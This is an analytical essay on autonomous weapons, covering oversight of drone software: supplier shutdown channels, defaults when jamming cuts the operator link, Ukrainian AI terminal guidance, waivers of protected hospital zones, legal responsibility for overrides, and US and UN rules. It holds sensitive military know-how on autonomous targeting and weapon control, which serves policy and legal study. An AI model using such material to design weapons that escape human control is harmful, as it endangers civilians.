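American policy now opposes supplier control. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also orders the update of Directive 3000.09, requires security agencies to ensure that "no commercial entity or adversary possesses the capability" to disable, degrade, or prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, or to materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

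Treating companies and adversaries alike makes sense as engineering, because a shutdown channel has the same effect whoever uses it. But the memorandum lets agencies meet the requirement "through contractual clauses or other means", and a clause alone leaves the channel in place. A company that promises never to switch off the drones can still do so, and so can an intruder in its network.

Under the memorandum, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, with exceptions of up to a year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) interprets this as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum does not explicitly mention such limits, and a contractual limit alone does not enable a company to disable anything.

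Cutting off the supplier would be risky too, because somebody has to fix flaws in the software. The memorandum allows modifications that the government knows about and approves, so it would permit a two-key rule for updates. The supplier would sign each new version, the army would test and sign it, and the drone would install it only on the ground and with both signatures. This would prevent the supplier from disarming the fleet by itself and an officer from loading a version that omits the hospital zone.

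## What the weapon should do when the link is lost

An enemy who cannot forge commands to the patrol drone may still be able to block every command its operator sends by jamming the radio link with noise, which requires no stolen codes. If the jamming works, the drone enters a state called lost link, in which it and its operator can no longer exchange messages. The operator can then neither stop nor authorize a shot, although the drone may still fly, see and aim normally.

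The link is likely to fail when an operator most needs it, because enemies jam signals where the fighting is. The drone's own movement can also break the connection. УНІАН's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, which draws on a Business Insider interview, describes this problem in the Hornet, a strike drone that Ukrainian forces control through a Starlink satellite terminal. In a steep dive, the Hornet's antenna can lose the satellites, so the operator may lose contact just as the drone goes in to strike.

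Designers have to decide what the weapon does when the link is lost. Jamming disarms a weapon that needs a continuous signal from the console to fire, but it prevents the operator from stopping one that may fire until it receives a stop command. The link can also fail in only one direction. If the operator's picture freezes but commands still get through, the operator should still be able to stop a shot, but should not be able to lift a constraint without seeing what is there.

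### Jamming and last-stretch guidance in Ukraine

Pilots steer many of Ukraine's small attack drones into their targets using video from an onboard camera. Russian jamming often cuts the signal in the last seconds, which can make the drone miss. Operators can instead control the drone through a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming does not affect and which still lets them call off the attack. But a fibre shortage is pushing makers and military units towards autonomous guidance, according to Yaroslav Azhniuk, who runs The Fourth Law, a company that sells such guidance (Censor.NET, *8-inch UB60D FPV drone with autonomous terminal guidance system codified*).

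With The Fourth Law's TFL-1 module, the operator picks a target on the screen, and the software tracks it with the camera and steers the drone to it. Інше ТВ's *Українські FPV-дрони отримали ШІ-наведення* (2025), citing a report in Le Monde, says that about 20 brigades were using the module, which cost $50 to $100, for the last 400 to 500 m of flight. One unit's first ten test launches all hit. A pilot from another unit reported that about half of 20 combat launches succeeded.

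By September 2026, hits with this kind of guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, according to РБК-Украина's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель*, which cites Brave1, the government's defence-technology programme. Brave1 and the defence ministry had also tested modules from seven companies. Each drone had to fly 2 km, lock on to a moving target from more than 500 m and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six companies managed this in at least two of three attempts.

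РБК-Україна's *Україна розширює застосування ШІ на фронті* reported in August that the ministry eventually wants every drone at the front to have machine vision and AI. On 7 October, LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) also described growing use and suggested that jamming may be losing its effect. These figures don't measure what share of attacks ends without a working link, and a tenfold rise could start from a small number.

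People still choose most of the targets. Pilots fly the drones by hand until the last stretch, according to *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026). Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst for a Ukrainian drone regiment, says in the Business Insider interview that all the systems now on the battlefield largely keep a human in the loop. The software may still influence which target the pilot chooses. UA.News' *Ukrainian Kolibri FPV drones have been equipped with an artificial intelligence module* describes a module that draws rectangles around possible targets, including ones the pilot might have missed, and homes in after the pilot confirms the attack.

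In June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with drones in Operation Spiderweb. By Ukraine's account, some drones that lost their signal continued along a planned route, and their warheads activated automatically when they detected targets.

An operator can abort an attack only while the link holds. 24 Канал's *Український FPV-дрон з ШІ навчився атакувати навіть після втрати зв'язку* (July 2026) gives the developers' account of the Kolibri 10 Advance, which carries a TFL-1 and can lock on from up to 1 km. They say the operator can change the aim point or correct the attack until the link fails, after which the drone finishes alone. At an assumed speed of 25 m/s, a drone that locks on at 500 m could fly for 20 seconds with nobody able to stop it, and one that locks on at 1 km could do so for 40 seconds. Brave1's test counted hits, so a drone could pass without showing that it could break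 off an attack.

### Five defaults

Finishing the attack is only one thing a weapon could do when it loses contact. Planners always choose the default response before launch, but their choice determines which decisions are left to the software.

| Default | Who holds control authority | What an enemy gains by jamming |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire and return | The planners, through orders loaded before launch | Safety from this drone while the jamming lasts |
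| Loiter and try to reconnect | The planners, until the operator is back in contact | Time, and a drone that uses up its fuel |
| Self-destruct | The planners | A destroyed drone for the price of some radio noise |
| Finish the approved attack | The operator for the choice of target, software for steering and firing, nobody for aborting | An attack that nobody can call off |
| Continue to choose targets | Software, within the planners' limits | A weapon without supervision, which decoys may mislead |

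Holding fire is the safest choice for people near the target, but it gives the enemy a reason to jam the link. The drone also has to find its way home, and the enemy may be jamming satellite navigation too. Some Ukrainian systems navigate instead by comparing camera images with stored satellite maps.

Loitering suits short interruptions. If the patrol drone has fuel for 40 minutes and needs 15 to get home, it can wait for up to 25 minutes, minus a reserve. It could spend that time returning to where the link last worked.

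Self-destruction stops an enemy from capturing the drone and studying its codes. But over a town, the wreckage may kill the people that a safe default is meant to protect. Self-destruction makes more sense as a last resort for a drone that cannot get home but can reach empty ground.

Letting the drone finish an approved attack prevents a jammer from stopping it by cutting the link, but the risk to civilians depends heavily on how long the attack takes. Suppose there is a 2% chance in any minute that a civilian will enter the danger area. Over 20 seconds the chance is about 0.7%, but over 20 minutes it is about 33%. Ukrainian last-stretch guidance mostly runs for seconds. A weapon that circles for 20 minutes on an old approval is much riskier, even though the formal division of authority is the same.

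The risk grows if the drone is allowed to look for new targets. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, an expert describes an operator guiding a drone to an area, where it searches for its target by itself after contact is lost. He warns that an error on a 200 km flight could make the drone a threat to civilians or friendly forces. An enemy could also jam the link and set out decoys, since no operator would be able to notice them. Jamming would also block any remote shutdown, yet Devitt notes that the International Committee of the Red Cross argues that people must be able to deactivate such weapons in time.

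### What the US directive requires

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 has no separate rule for a lost link. Under its general rule, a weapon that can't complete an engagement within its set limits must end the engagement or get further input from its operator. When the link is down, the operator can't provide that input, so such a weapon must end the engagement.

But a weapon that loses contact may still be able to stay within its limits. A drone that has locked on to an approved target 300 m away can probably complete the attack in the right place and on time, and this rule does not forbid it. The directive counts jamming and degraded communications as causes of failure. It adds that minimising failures does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking.

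The area limit was new in 2023. *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) concludes that the Pentagon therefore cannot field autonomous weapons that operate without limits on time and geographic area. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original directive in 2012, also points out that the new edition calls for "sufficient confidence" that weapons will meet these requirements, while the old one called for the department to "ensure" that they would.

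Another change he describes makes the link more important. Under the old edition, some supervised defensive weapons could skip the senior review only if people were on site, where they could shut down a faulty weapon by hand. The 2023 edition allows the exemption even if the supervisors are connected only through a network. If that network fails, nobody may be close enough to shut the weapon down by hand. The exemption covers attacks on equipment such as missiles and vehicles, but not on people.

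### Orders given before launch

To handle a loss of contact, Devitt proposes an advance control directive, a set of instructions and limits that a commander accepts before launch. She models it on the advance care directive, in which patients record the treatments they would refuse if they could no longer decide for themselves.

To write the directive, the commander works through possible situations in simulation with lawyers, engineers and operational experts. They can slow the simulation down when an operation would be too fast for a person to follow, or speed it up when it would be too dull. The directive describes the weapon, the terrain and weather it suits, the missions it may carry out, the legal obligations, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for what. When the link is lost, the weapon compares what its sensors detect with the scenarios in the directive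 and takes only the actions the directive allows. It records its actions and gives the commander the record when contact resumes.

Devitt's less controversial examples include robots that search tunnels for trapped miners and torpedoes sent to disable a ship. She argues that if an autonomous weapon is justified in some case, it should have such a directive, but she does not endorse any particular weapon.

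Changes that nobody foresaw are a harder test. Suppose a more autonomous version of the patrol drone has a directive that lets it attack one approved mortar for up to ten minutes after losing contact. The link fails at 14:00, and at 14:04 a family walks up to the mortar. Devitt's scheme has the weapon look for differences from the information in the directive, so the planners could order it to hold fire if it counts more people near the mortar than the operator saw at approval. The drone would not necessarily have to recognise the family as civilians.

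That rule fails if smoke hides the family. It also fails if the three crew members run away and three townspeople take shelter in the same spot, because the count is still three. In either case, the drone would follow its directive exactly and carry out an attack that its commander would have stopped.

Devitt concedes much of this. She cites extensive evidence that advance care directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and real cases are too varied to discuss beforehand. She replies that designers can limit a machine to a few functions that people can plan for. She also argues that the machine will not depart from what they authorised, but the family needs the drone to depart from its plan.

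The medical comparison is also weaker in two respects. A relative or doctor at the bedside applies the patient's directive to what has happened, but the drone has nobody to do this. The family near the mortar also has not agreed to anything, unlike patients, who sign directives about their own bodies. Devitt acknowledges that the commander is not in physical danger, but she thinks the legal and moral burden is a real risk.

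An advance directive can preserve human command in the situations its writers imagined. It can cover some others by telling the weapon to hold fire when the scene stops matching the plan, but only if the weapon detects the mismatch. Devitt gives the example of a classifier that identifies cardboard cut-outs as a truck with 95% confidence. So limiting the weapon to a few seconds of operation, or to an area without civilians, probably protects people better than a longer list of scenarios. A torpedo in open sea can meet these limits far more easily than a drone over a town.

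### The patrol drone in three cases

Suppose the operator has marked a mortar on open ground, and the link fails before he approves the attack. The drone has no authority to fire and should not guess that approval was coming. Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute, wants designers to plan a "degraded-mode floor", a set of things the weapon may go on doing. The drone could keep its camera on the mortar for a few minutes, then return. Holding fire gives the mortar crew time to shell the town, and people may die unless the unit has another weapon within range.

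If the link fails after the operator approves a shot, what the weapon should do depends mainly on the delay between approval and firing. In the earlier example, the software waited three seconds for the drone to level out. It seems reasonable to let that shot go ahead if it still passes every onboard check, because the scene can hardly have changed since the operator approved it. A delay of twenty minutes was acceptable only because the operator could keep watching and cancel. Without the link the operator can do neither, so the approval should lapse. The planners could set the limit for firing without the link at five seconds after approval.

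While the link is down, the operator may not know whether the drone has fired at the mortar, and might ask a howitzer crew to attack it too. When contact returns, the drone should report what it did and discard any expired order. If it kept the order, it might fire at the wreck as soldiers arrive to inspect it.

In the last case, the mortar is in the hospital car park and has fired on the town. The operator and an officer outside the unit have lifted the constraint on the hospital grounds for that one target, and the operator has ordered the shot. The link fails while the drone is flying round a building to get a clear line. Under an ordinary approval, the drone would have a few seconds to finish the attack, but here the software has stopped enforcing the zone that would normally protect the patients.

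### Whether a waiver should expire with the link

The case for expiry rests on what replaced the constraint. While the zone was in force, the map protected the hospital. After the waiver, the protection came from two people who had looked at the scene, one of whom was still watching and could press stop. If the link fails and the waiver survives, the patients have neither protection. The firing rule in which a stop always wins needs only one addition:

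firing allowed = fixed constraints met AND (governor permits OR (valid release AND link working)) AND NOT stop

Oktenli's proposal for sensors supports this. He wants each permission tied to the evidence that justified it, so that an old authorisation no longer applies when the evidence changes. The evidence for a waiver includes the judgement of the people who granted it, and once the link is lost they can't check whether that judgement still holds.

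The addition is needed even though the waiver should already have a time limit. If a waiver lasts a minute and the link fails after five seconds, a drone that can choose its own targets could fire into the hospital grounds unsupervised for the remaining 55 seconds. On the ordinary patrol drone, which fires only on an operator's order, the addition matters mainly when a shot is pending.

If the waiver lapses when the link is lost, the mortar crew can get its sanctuary back by jamming, and people in the town may die as a result. But the crew regains only the protection that the hospital gave it before the waiver, and the drone can keep tracking it. Keeping the waiver in force would help most when the drone could fire almost at once, and a short grace period allows those shots. If the drone needs longer, the risk that someone has walked into the car park grows.

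A grace period is necessary because radio links often drop out briefly. If the link failed for half a second every minute, a rule with no grace period would cancel most releases before anyone could use them, after two people had spent perhaps two minutes granting each one. A person walking at 1.5 m/s would move only 3 m in a two-second grace period before the zone came back into force, but could move 45 m in a 30-second one.

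An enemy could still jam in bursts, which Oktenli warns can be cheaper and harder to locate than constant jamming. Each burst longer than two seconds would force the officers to start again. The waiver should never return automatically with the signal, but to limit the disruption, the drone could allow a quick renewal if its camera had kept the mortar in view throughout. Both officers would look at the new picture and press a button once. If the camera had lost the mortar, they would have to repeat the full procedure.

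Some waivers can outlast the link. An operator who has lifted the limit on motor temperature to save a platoon has put only the drone at risk, and the limit could stay lifted while the drone flies home. A stop override should also outlast the link. If the drone cancelled stop overrides whenever contact failed, an enemy could restore its permission to fire by jamming it.

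## Law and responsibility after an override

Suppose the operator and an officer lift the zone around the hospital, the drone fires into the car park, and the supposed mortar turns out to have been a stretcher frame. Investigators then have to decide who was at fault. They will look at the operator and the commander, which here means any officer who ordered the shot, approved the release or ran the unit. They may also look at the constraint author, who decided what the software would block, and the supplier that built the software.

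The drone has no legal duties. A UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons has drafted elements of a possible agreement. Its December draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), includes the principle that the law of war "imposes obligations on States, parties to armed conflict and individuals, not on machines".

Under Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, a state is responsible for everything the members of its armed forces do and may have to pay compensation for violations. This applies even if no court can establish which of its people was at fault.

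### The duty to call off an attack

Article 57 of the protocol requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military and has no special protection. They must also take all feasible precautions in choosing their weapons and methods. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time, including military circumstances.

The article also requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. Because this duty is not limited to those who plan or decide on an attack, it makes sense to apply it to anyone who can still call the attack off, including an operator at a console.

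A stop override is the obvious way to carry out this duty, but the article does not require every weapon to have one. Artillery is lawful even though nobody can recall a shell after firing it. The lack of a stop matters more for a weapon that circles for twenty minutes after approval, because a reason to stop has much more time to become apparent.

A release has a different legal effect because whoever lifts the zone and orders the shot is deciding on an attack. They have to verify the target themselves and cannot rely on the planners' work from that morning. For a hospital, they normally also have to check that the fighters were warned, were given a reasonable time to comply where appropriate, and ignored the warning. Arkin's operators tick off each violated constraint on a list, which could also include who gave the warning and when.

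### Orders that a soldier must refuse

A soldier who commits a war crime on orders usually cannot use the order as an excuse. The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, allows the excuse only if the soldier had a legal obligation to obey, did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. American military law has a similar rule. In the classic case, a German submarine sank the hospital ship *Llandovery Castle* in 1918 and then fired on the lifeboats. A German court convicted two of the submarine's officers in 1921 because anyone would have known that the order to fire on them was illegal.

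"Manifestly" is a high standard. An order to fire on lifeboats meets it, but an order to shoot at what looks like a mortar in a hospital car park probably does not, since such a shot can sometimes be lawful. The patrol drone's zone is much cruder because it blocks every shot into the grounds, whether the order is plainly criminal, doubtful or lawful.

Neither Article 57 nor the duty to refuse applies to the software, but a constraint can still affect people's legal duties. An order that seemed routine may be manifestly unlawful once the console has displayed "the aim point is inside a protected hospital".

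The duty to take all feasible precautions might also require a force to keep the zone check on during an override. If the check works just as well while the operator is flying, keeping it on has almost no drawback, and a lawyer could argue that switching it off without a reason breaches Article 57. The counterargument is that the article requires care but leaves the method open. Careful crews have met the requirement for decades with aircraft that had no such check. The case for a breach is stronger against a force that disables the check than against one that never bought it, which is slightly awkward because it could discourage armies from buying it.

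Additional Protocol I does not bind the United States or Turkey as a treaty, because neither has joined it, although the United States accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

### Who answers in four cases

An override can go wrong when someone releases a shot they should have stopped, or stops one they should have allowed. People may also die because nobody pressed stop, or because the machine blocked a shot. The table gives an example of what would put each person at fault, which includes breaches of discipline or contract as well as crimes.

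| Case | Operator | Commander | Constraint author | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful release: the drone hits two porters in the car park | Fired without looking properly | Gave the second code without asking any questions | Wrote a warning that named the wrong building | Concealed that the classifier confuses stretchers with mortars |
| Wrongful stop: the mortar crew goes on to shell the town | Stopped a lawful shot for no plausible reason | Gave unclear orders about when to stop | Set the display to flag almost everything as a civilian | Delivered a camera picture below the agreed quality |
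| Failure to stop: a family walks up to the mortar before the drone fires | Saw the family in time and did nothing | Gave one operator too many drones to watch | Left out the second check at the moment of release | Built a console on which a frozen picture looks live |
| Refusal: the drone will not fire, and the mortar kills people | Never asked for a release that the rules allowed | Left nobody on duty who could approve a release | Left an old zone on the map after the hospital had moved | Delivered a check that blocks shots outside the zone |

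More than one person can be at fault in the same case. Bellaby argues that responsibility is not a fixed quantity, which fits the first row well because an operator's carelessness does not excuse a careless officer, and neither person's carelessness excuses a supplier that hid a defect.

### A wrongful release

Arkin and colleagues have the simplest answer to who is responsible for a wrongful weapon release. They say it is the operators, who have explicitly accepted all responsibility. They tie this to the claim that an override turns the weapon into an extension of its operator, but explicit acceptance could be useful even if that claim is wrong.

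The record is useful mainly as evidence. It shows that two people knew about the hospital, which of them approved the shot, and when. It also protects the operator, because a superior who sent the second code cannot later claim that the operator acted alone.

An operator's acceptance of responsibility cannot do everything Arkin and colleagues want it to. Ticking a box to accept responsibility does not excuse an engineer who knew that the classifier confused stretchers with mortars. It also does not turn an honest mistake into a war crime. The Rome Statute makes it a crime to attack a hospital intentionally, and an operator who reasonably believed that the mortar was real and that the hospital grounds had lawfully lost their protection because of it did not intend to attack a protected hospital. The operator may still have been negligent, which is usually a matter for military discipline.

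A commander who orders a crime is responsible for it. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can also be responsible for subordinates' crimes that he or she knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. If the logs show one operator releasing shots into protected zones every week, the commander has a duty to investigate. But the doctrine covers only crimes by people. A drone that misidentifies a stretcher has not committed a crime, so in that case the commander is responsible only for his or her own decisions.

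Tan considers it unclear whether a commander who approved an attack on a tank formation would be responsible if a swarm broke the law while hunting the scattered tanks. An open-ended waiver makes responsibility similarly unclear. If the more autonomous version of the drone fires at a stretcher twenty minutes after two officers lifted the zone to allow an attack on a mortar, each officer can fairly claim to have approved something else. This is another reason to limit a waiver to one target and a short time.

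The supplier is often hard to sue. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected military contractors from many claims over design defects. The protection applies if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not. A company that disclosed the stretcher problem would therefore be in a much stronger position than one that kept quiet. NSPM-11 also bars vendors from altering deployed systems without government approval, so a company could hardly be held responsible for the government's delay in approving a repair.

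### A wrongful stop

Suppose a drone is about to fire at a mortar on open ground. The operator sees a small figure beside the mortar and presses stop. The figure turns out to be a sandbag, and the mortar crew goes on to kill four townspeople.

The law of war limits attacks and almost never requires them, so an operator who stops a lawful shot has not committed a war crime, even if the consequences are terrible. If the figure could reasonably have been a child, the operator did what Article 57 is meant to encourage. Military law may still punish an operator for disobeying an order or neglecting a duty, and it would treat one who stopped the shot to help the enemy very differently from one who misread a blurred picture.

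This makes the law uneven in much the same way as Arkin's design, which lets one person stop the weapon but requires two to release it. A wrongful release may lead to a criminal trial, while a wrongful stop, except in the worst cases, leads at most to a disciplinary hearing. The families of the four townspeople may find that hard to accept. But if operators faced prison for every stop that turned out badly, they would hesitate to stop the weapon when the small figure really was a child.

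### A failure to stop

The duty to cancel applies most directly to an operator who had a stop button and did not use it. Additional Protocol I also covers violations that result from a failure to act when there was a duty to act, so inaction is not in itself a defence.

Responsibility depends on when the danger became apparent, and to whom. The operator has no realistic chance to respond if the family walks into view two seconds before the munition leaves the drone, but is probably at fault if the family stands beside the mortar for two minutes while the operator reads messages. In cases between these, responsibility depends on how the unit arranged the work. A commander who gives one person six drones to watch makes it likely that the person will miss something, so if the family was visible on only one of six screens, most of the blame may belong to the commander.

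The software may also receive data that the operator does not see. Suppose three people were near the mortar when the strike was approved and the drone's thermal camera now detects four, but the console does not show the count. Nobody has breached the duty to cancel, because nobody knew of the danger, but the constraint author could have made the drone hold fire or alert the operator if the count rose. The planning duty in Article 57 fits this case better because it covers precautions that people could have taken beforehand.

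### A refusal that costs lives

If a drone refuses to fire on a mortar and the mortar then kills twelve people, the operator bears the least responsibility, provided the operator requested any release the design allowed. The commander may have to explain why no second officer was on duty or why the unit had no other weapon within range.

Whether the constraint author is at fault depends on why the zone was there. If the hospital had moved out a month earlier and nobody updated the map, this is ordinary negligence. Fault is much harder to find if the zone was correct and the force had deliberately made it fixed, knowing that it would sometimes block lawful shots. Armies already give troops rules of engagement stricter than the law, and soldiers sometimes die because of them. Whoever adopts such a rule should answer for it politically and professionally, but has not broken the law of war.

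The drone's refusal to fire may have been legally correct. If nobody had warned the mortar crew in the car park, the hospital may still have had its protection at the time. The crew would then be to blame for the deaths, because the law also forbids using a hospital as a shield.

### Whether to punish interventions

In their Lieber Institute article, Jensen and Sharp propose how states should assign responsibility once they field weapons that usually make better decisions than people. Under their proposal, a person who intervenes and makes things worse would bear the responsibility, whether they stopped the weapon from working properly or made it act unlawfully. If the intervention was justifiable in the circumstances, nobody would be punished, however it turned out.

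This has the merit of judging people by what they could have known. It would clear the operator who mistook a sandbag for a child, and might have spared the Patriot director the reprimand that Hawley attributed to hindsight. It would also give an angry officer a reason to hesitate before releasing a shot into a hospital.

Jensen and Sharp also want to overcome people's reluctance to overrule accurate machines, but they propose no matching penalty for someone who should have intervened and didn't. An operator who fears punishment only for intervening can avoid it by doing nothing.

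A small calculation shows where this matters. The earlier example of the 1,000 attacks compared an unlawful attack that kills three people with lost attacks of which one in five costs a life. Let q be the probability that the software is wrong. If the software permits the shot, stopping it saves lives on average when:

3q > 0.2 × (1 − q), so q > 0.0625

If the software blocks the shot, releasing it saves lives on average when:

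0.2q > 3 × (1 − q), so q > 0.9375

The operator should therefore stop a shot if they think there is at least about a 6% chance that the software is wrong, but release a shot the software has blocked only if they think that chance is at least about 94%. Now suppose the operator thinks only about avoiding punishment.

| Override | Best for the people at risk | If wrong action and wrong inaction carry equal penalties | If only wrong interventions carry a penalty |
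|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Intervene above 6% | Intervene above 50% | Never intervene |
| Release | Intervene above 94% | Intervene above 50% | Never intervene |

Punishing operators only for intervening discourages both releases and stops. This does little harm in the case of releases, which should be rare anyway, but it is disastrous in the case of stops. Equal penalties for wrongly intervening and wrongly failing to intervene would make operators too willing to release and too reluctant to stop. To match the best thresholds, a force would have to treat a wrongful release as 15 times as serious as a wrongful failure to release, and a wrongful failure to stop as 15 times as serious as a wrongful stop.

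Real operators care about more than punishment, and Jensen and Sharp would excuse justifiable mistakes, so the effect would be weaker than in the table. But an operator with a few seconds to decide can't know what a board will find justifiable a year later. A force that adopted their proposal could avoid most of the problem by applying it strictly to releases and presuming a stop was justified without clear evidence of bad faith.

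### The operator as a place to put the blame

A serious objection to this is that the operator may have no real power. If software finds the target, steers the drone and times the shot, while a tired operator has only a few seconds and a poor picture, the operator may serve mainly to take the blame. That would protect the commander, who could point to the operator's button, and the supplier, who could point to the manual.

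Jensen and Sharp accept part of this for commanders. They compare some features of a weapon's design with unforeseeable weather, which can also change a weapon's effects without making the commander responsible. The same reasoning should protect operators, because a stop button gives little control to someone who learns of the danger too late to press it.

An operator can always claim to have had too little time, and if investigators accepted that every time, nobody would be held responsible. Investigators need a record of what the operator saw and when. Suppose the log shows that a family appeared on the operator's screen at 14:04:10 and a drone fired at 14:04:13. An attentive operator who needs 10 seconds to act could not have saved the family, so investigators should ask who chose the delay between approval and firing, and why the drone did not check the scene again. If the family appeared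 at 14:02, the operator had about two minutes to stop the drone and has much more to explain.

When a warship has seven seconds to stop a missile, most of the responsibility has to lie with the people who decided beforehand when the gun could fire by itself. This leaves no gap in responsibility, because they had time to think and can defend their decision.

The UN group's draft recommends understandable displays, proper instructions and training to promote human responsibility. It also recommends measures against automation bias. A state that gives its operators none of these has a weak case for blaming them. The draft also requires states to investigate incidents that may have broken the law of war.

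### American rules on overrides

None of the American provisions described here requires a weapon's constraints to stay in force or to lapse when a person takes the controls.

The 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09 comes closest to addressing an override in its rules for displays and controls, which call for clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions. A designer could make such a procedure shut down the weapon or switch off its protected zones. As Tan explains, the directive also requires people who authorise or operate these weapons to follow the law of war, safety rules and military doctrine. An operator who lifts the protected zone around a hospital therefore keeps every legal duty, but the directive does not specify whether the drone keeps its own check.

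A new edition of the directive may change this. NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum, gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive, which put the deadline at about 3 September. *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (Constantin, 2026) summarised the memorandum as accelerating the military's use of AI. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new edition by late November, though it may have finished one without announcing it. Tan's suggestions for the update concern how specific a "specific target group" must be and how to classify AI agents that plan operations, and would not change the directive's treatment of overrides.

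Congress may also write rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft of the annual defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. Under the draft, commanders and operators would have to be able to "exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Weapons would have to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or terminate, and have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control. They would also have to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets.

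The requirement for manual control is the most relevant and the most ambiguous. Under it, a person at the controls counts as the safe state when something goes wrong. Suppose the patrol drone's software crashes and a fail-safe hands the controls to the operator. A zone check that runs separately would keep working, but one that runs on the same computer would fail too, leaving the operator with a weapon that has no protected zone at a moment when everyone is confused. Both designs seem to enable manual control, so a rule in these terms would still allow the worse one.

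The bill's other provisions would help investigators. They could use records of how the software chose a target to determine whether the operator or the classifier made the mistake, and a proposed repository would collect system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The repository would be more useful if it also covered overrides by people, because a wrongful release isn't always a system failure. The Pentagon's operational test office would check that weapons work as expected against real adversaries, but the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

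The committee's draft categorically bans the use of autonomy and AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Congress can evidently write an absolute limit, but for conventional weapons the committee chose a much less strict standard, human judgement.

The draft is not law, and its rules on overrides could change or disappear in negotiations over the final bill. In October, The National Law Review noted that another provision, which would create a command for robotic systems, existed only in the Senate committee's version and might not reach the final bill.

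### The UN talks

The UN group's texts deal mainly with limiting a weapon beforehand and stopping it. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, a commentary by the law lecturer Elliot Winter, quotes an April 2026 summary by the group's chair. The summary calls on states to operate autonomous weapons under a responsible chain of command, confine them to a defined perimeter, and ensure that people can deactivate them "in a timely manner".

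Deactivation is less precise than a stop override because it ends the whole mission. The December 2025 draft let states provide timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism such as self-destruction, so a weapon that nobody could contact after launch might comply if it eventually destroyed itself.

Winter objects that the summary leaves out intervention. He cites a survey by Amanda Musco Eklund of Umeå University, who found proposals ranging from the ability to cancel, suspend or modify an attack to direct human control "at all times". Winter prefers the stricter proposals, partly because software may treat all men of military age as fighters. Permanent direct control would remove most of what makes these weapons useful, and would be impossible for a ship's gun in the last seconds. It would also not settle whether the person in control could fire into a protected zone.

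The summary's rule about changing constraints applies only to the machine. States should ensure that the weapon's mission parameters "cannot significantly be modified by the system". The December draft makes this clearer by adding "without human intervention". The text does not stop an operator from redrawing the hospital zone, though software may not do so by itself. Winter summarises the requirement as "fixed mission parameters", which is stronger than the words he quotes.

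The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) calls the report "significantly watered down". At a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, defended the report as a product of compromise and called it a "monumental result".

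One change in the final text is relevant to overrides. The December draft described an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. In another automatically generated United Nations transcript, the chair explains that the words "is capable of" in the September version apply to the whole description, so a weapon's purpose and primary function do not matter. The description excludes weapons that attack only a specific group of targets chosen by people.

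On this reading, the ordinary patrol drone is not covered, because its operator marks every target. The more autonomous version is covered even while an operator flies it by hand, because it can still choose targets, so the recommended limits on area, duration and targets would still apply.

This comes closer than anything else in these texts to requiring that constraints survive an override, but it falls well short. The limits are duties of states, which could meet them by giving the operator an order, without building anything into the drone. Some states also read the report narrowly. Turkey stated for the record that the report creates no new obligations, and that its references to human judgement and control set no new legal standards and do not require constant direct control. It also stated that one paragraph does not prevent weapons from acting autonomously within limits that a person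 has authorised beforehand.

The review conference in November could have made these elements the basis for a treaty. It ended on 21 November with a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording weakened during the last night. A majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By 2 a.m. the text proposed negotiating an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. By 3:30 a.m. the word "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions were both gone, reportedly because Russia objected. Løvold supports a treaty and regards the result as a veto for Russia and the United States.

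UN officials were more hopeful. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the expert group has two years to develop the instrument and may recommend that it become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding agreement remained open. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had supported a call for negotiations in October.

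The decision sets up a process but contains no rule on overrides. The group could add one, such as a requirement that a weapon's protected zones stay in force when a person takes the controls, unless an authorised person lifts them separately. Russia told the preparatory meeting that states should choose their own forms and methods of human control. The group works by consensus, so Russia or any other member could block such a rule.
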